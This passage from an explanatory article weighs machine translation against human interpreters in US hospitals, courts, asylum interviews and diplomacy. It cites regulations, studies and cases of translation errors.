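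Regular users were even keener, at 79%, but people who disliked the product had probably stopped using it. According to MultiLingual's *Wordly Releases The 2026 State of AI Translation & Captions Report*, 88% of those surveyed had adopted AI interpretation. That figure doesn't measure how much work interpreters lost, since Wordly itself says that multilingual audiences used to depend on a bilingual colleague or the assumption that English was probably fine. A better survey would count how many companies had dropped interpreters and how many of those had hired them back.

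### Hospitals

US hospitals have much less freedom. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its detailed rules, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, require a hospital to offer a free, qualified interpreter whenever a patient needs interpreting to have meaningful access to care.

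A hospital can use machine translation for documents, but a qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex, technical or non-literal. Consent forms and instructions for taking medicine at home need this review, but directions to the car park probably don't.

A reviewer can correct a translated document before the patient reads it, but this doesn't work for live speech, because anyone who could check every sentence in time could do the interpreting themselves. The rule on human review refers to "text". According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the wider framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI, and a qualified interpreter must follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. A cautious hospital lawyer would therefore keep human interpreters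 no matter how accurate the software became.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) based its caution about machine translation on studies that predate today's models. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* quotes the 2024 rule as describing error rates in all the studies reviewed as "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Those findings don't establish whether current models are accurate enough for that use.

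The review requirement is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, but the other provisions stand (Federal Register, 2026). HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination by national origin, the category that covers language.

In July HHS also stopped treating unintended discriminatory effects as violations of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older ban on discrimination by bodies that receive federal money. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, says the change affects only the Title VI regulations. HHS still enforces some communication rules. In September it announced a settlement with a Pennsylvania hospital over a deaf patient's emergency care, though that case was about disability (HHS, 2026).

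It is less clear whether hospitals comply. Dynamic Language, a translation company, says that most health systems use some machine translation for patients and that most can't show from their records which texts a human reviewed. The company has a reason to exaggerate, because it sells services to hospitals with this problem.

Unreviewed machine translations can be dangerous. In 2021 Breena Taira and colleagues published a test of Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Spulak (2025), in *Machine Translation*, quotes its accuracy figures as 94% for Spanish but only 55% for Armenian. One Armenian translation advised the patient to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen. The reader would have noticed that error, but a wrong dose is more dangerous because it looks normal.

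Patients who have no interpreter also get hurt. In 1980 a Florida hospital admitted Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old in a coma. His Cuban family said he was *intoxicado*, meaning ill from something he had eaten or drunk. The doctors heard "intoxicated" and treated him for a drug overdose while he bled into his brain. He lost the use of his arms and legs, and the settlement was worth about $71 million over his lifetime. Nobody had called a professional interpreter because everyone thought they understood each other. A current model would probably have explained the word correctly if anyone had thought to use one.

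Relatives are a poor substitute for professional interpreters. Glenn Flores and colleagues studied 57 visits to children's emergency departments and reported in 2012 that 12% of professional interpreters' errors could have affected the patient's care. The figure was 22% for untrained interpreters, such as relatives, and 20% when there was no interpreter. The Section 1557 rule therefore bans hospitals from relying on children to interpret, except briefly in an emergency, and restricts the use of other relatives. But when no professional is available, such as late at night, the choice may be between a relative and a translation app. The app could be the better option even if it is worse than a professional.

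### Courts

Courts have the strictest rules. Most US states require certification for court interpreters, and federal courts certify interpreters in Spanish, Navajo and Haitian Creole, according to BLS. Federal rules of evidence also require an interpreter to swear to translate truthfully, and software can't take an oath or be punished for breaking one.

In guidance for the National Center for State Courts, Spulak tells courts never to use machine translation in hearings or to convey legal information. The guidance allows it for brief, simple exchanges outside the courtroom and for drafts that a professional will review. A mistranslated date could make someone miss a hearing and lose the case by default.

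Orange County, California, uses a machine translation system adapted to legal Spanish and Vietnamese, and certified translators and interpreters check its output, according to the State Justice Institute, which funds court projects. The institute reports better accuracy, lower costs and faster cases.

Other California courts were less careful. CRLA's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter from legal aid lawyers and other advocates, says that at least 32 county courts, more than half the state's total, used a voice translation app at counters and help desks at some point between about 2020 and 2026. The app produced "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and turned DUI (drunk driving) into IUD (a contraceptive device). CRLA says advocates found the errors in court data obtained through public records requests. They chose the worst examples and gave no error rate, but the case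 shows that courts can use a bad tool for years without anyone stopping them.

The same letter gives examples of people left without an interpreter. In a Los Angeles eviction case, two judicial officers pressed a Cantonese-speaking tenant to go ahead without one. In one instance, the court asked the tenant's lawyer to interpret, although they shared no language. In Yuba County, staff gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence a restraining order form in English and told her to use Google Translate. A good translation model would have helped her, though less than a person who spoke Dari.

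Government policy has meanwhile shifted towards machines for reasons other than accuracy. In July 2025 the Justice Department told federal agencies to consider offering some services only in English and encouraged "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation", MeriTalk reports. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that this memo doesn't bind state bodies that receive federal money. But in December the department also dropped its Title VI ban on policies with unintended discriminatory effects (Federal Register, 2025). A state court that installs a bad translation tool now faces less risk of federal action, although state law may still require better translation. This may be part of the reason if courts use more machine translation next year.

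### Asylum interviews

Asylum officers and judges compare what an applicant says at different times and treat contradictions as a sign of lying, so a small translation error can decide a case. The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 on a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan who told interviewers she had gone through one event alone, but whose written statement seemed to mention other people. A US court rejected her claim. A translator later found that software had changed "I" to "we".

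Spulak also cites a 2023 Guardian report on language apps in asylum cases. It described a Brazilian man in US detention who had to rely on an app that handled his Portuguese poorly. Software also translated the city name Belo Horizonte as "beautiful horizon".

These stories come largely from people who work as translators or support them, and nobody knows how common such errors are. The software was older, and a current model would be much less likely to confuse "I" and "we". But an applicant who reads no English still can't check the translation, and may only learn about a mistake when the judge brings it up.

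The US system uses people where somebody has to take responsibility. A translator must certify in writing that the English version of a document is complete and accurate. Since September 2023, asylum applicants outside the immigration courts who aren't fluent in English have had to bring their own interpreter to the interview. If they don't, the government can treat them as having missed it. The rule saves the government money, but an applicant who speaks a language with few speakers may have nobody to bring except a relative.

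### Diplomacy and international bodies

International organisations automate a lot of written translation. The European Commission has its own machine translation service, eTranslation, and UN translators work with software called eLUNa, which suggests wording from earlier documents. Politico reported in 2023 that the Commission had cut its translation staff by about 17% in a decade, though EU institutions were required to reduce staff generally.

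People still have to approve the final text, partly because the translation can be law. EU regulations exist in 24 languages, and every version has equal force. The UN has had a similar problem since 1967, when Security Council Resolution 242 called for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied" in that year's war. The French version uses *des territoires occupés*, which can mean "from *the* occupied territories". Diplomats have argued ever since about whether Israel was required to leave all of them. A better translation engine wouldn't have settled this, because the English was deliberately vague.

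Human interpreters still handle speech at the UN and in high-level talks. The US State Department tests freelance interpreters before adding them to its roster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects military and national security needs to create more jobs. At a summit, each leader normally brings an interpreter, so neither has to trust the other's. A foreign ministry could give its diplomats a private model for the same purpose, if it accepted the risk of the errors in meaning described earlier.

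Interpreters are sometimes the only other people in the room. Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met for about two hours in Helsinki in 2018 with only their interpreters present. Democrats in Congress wanted to question the American interpreter, Marina Gross, about what the two men had said, but Republicans blocked them. Translation software might have left a complete recording, which Congress could have demanded and a foreign intelligence service could have tried to steal.
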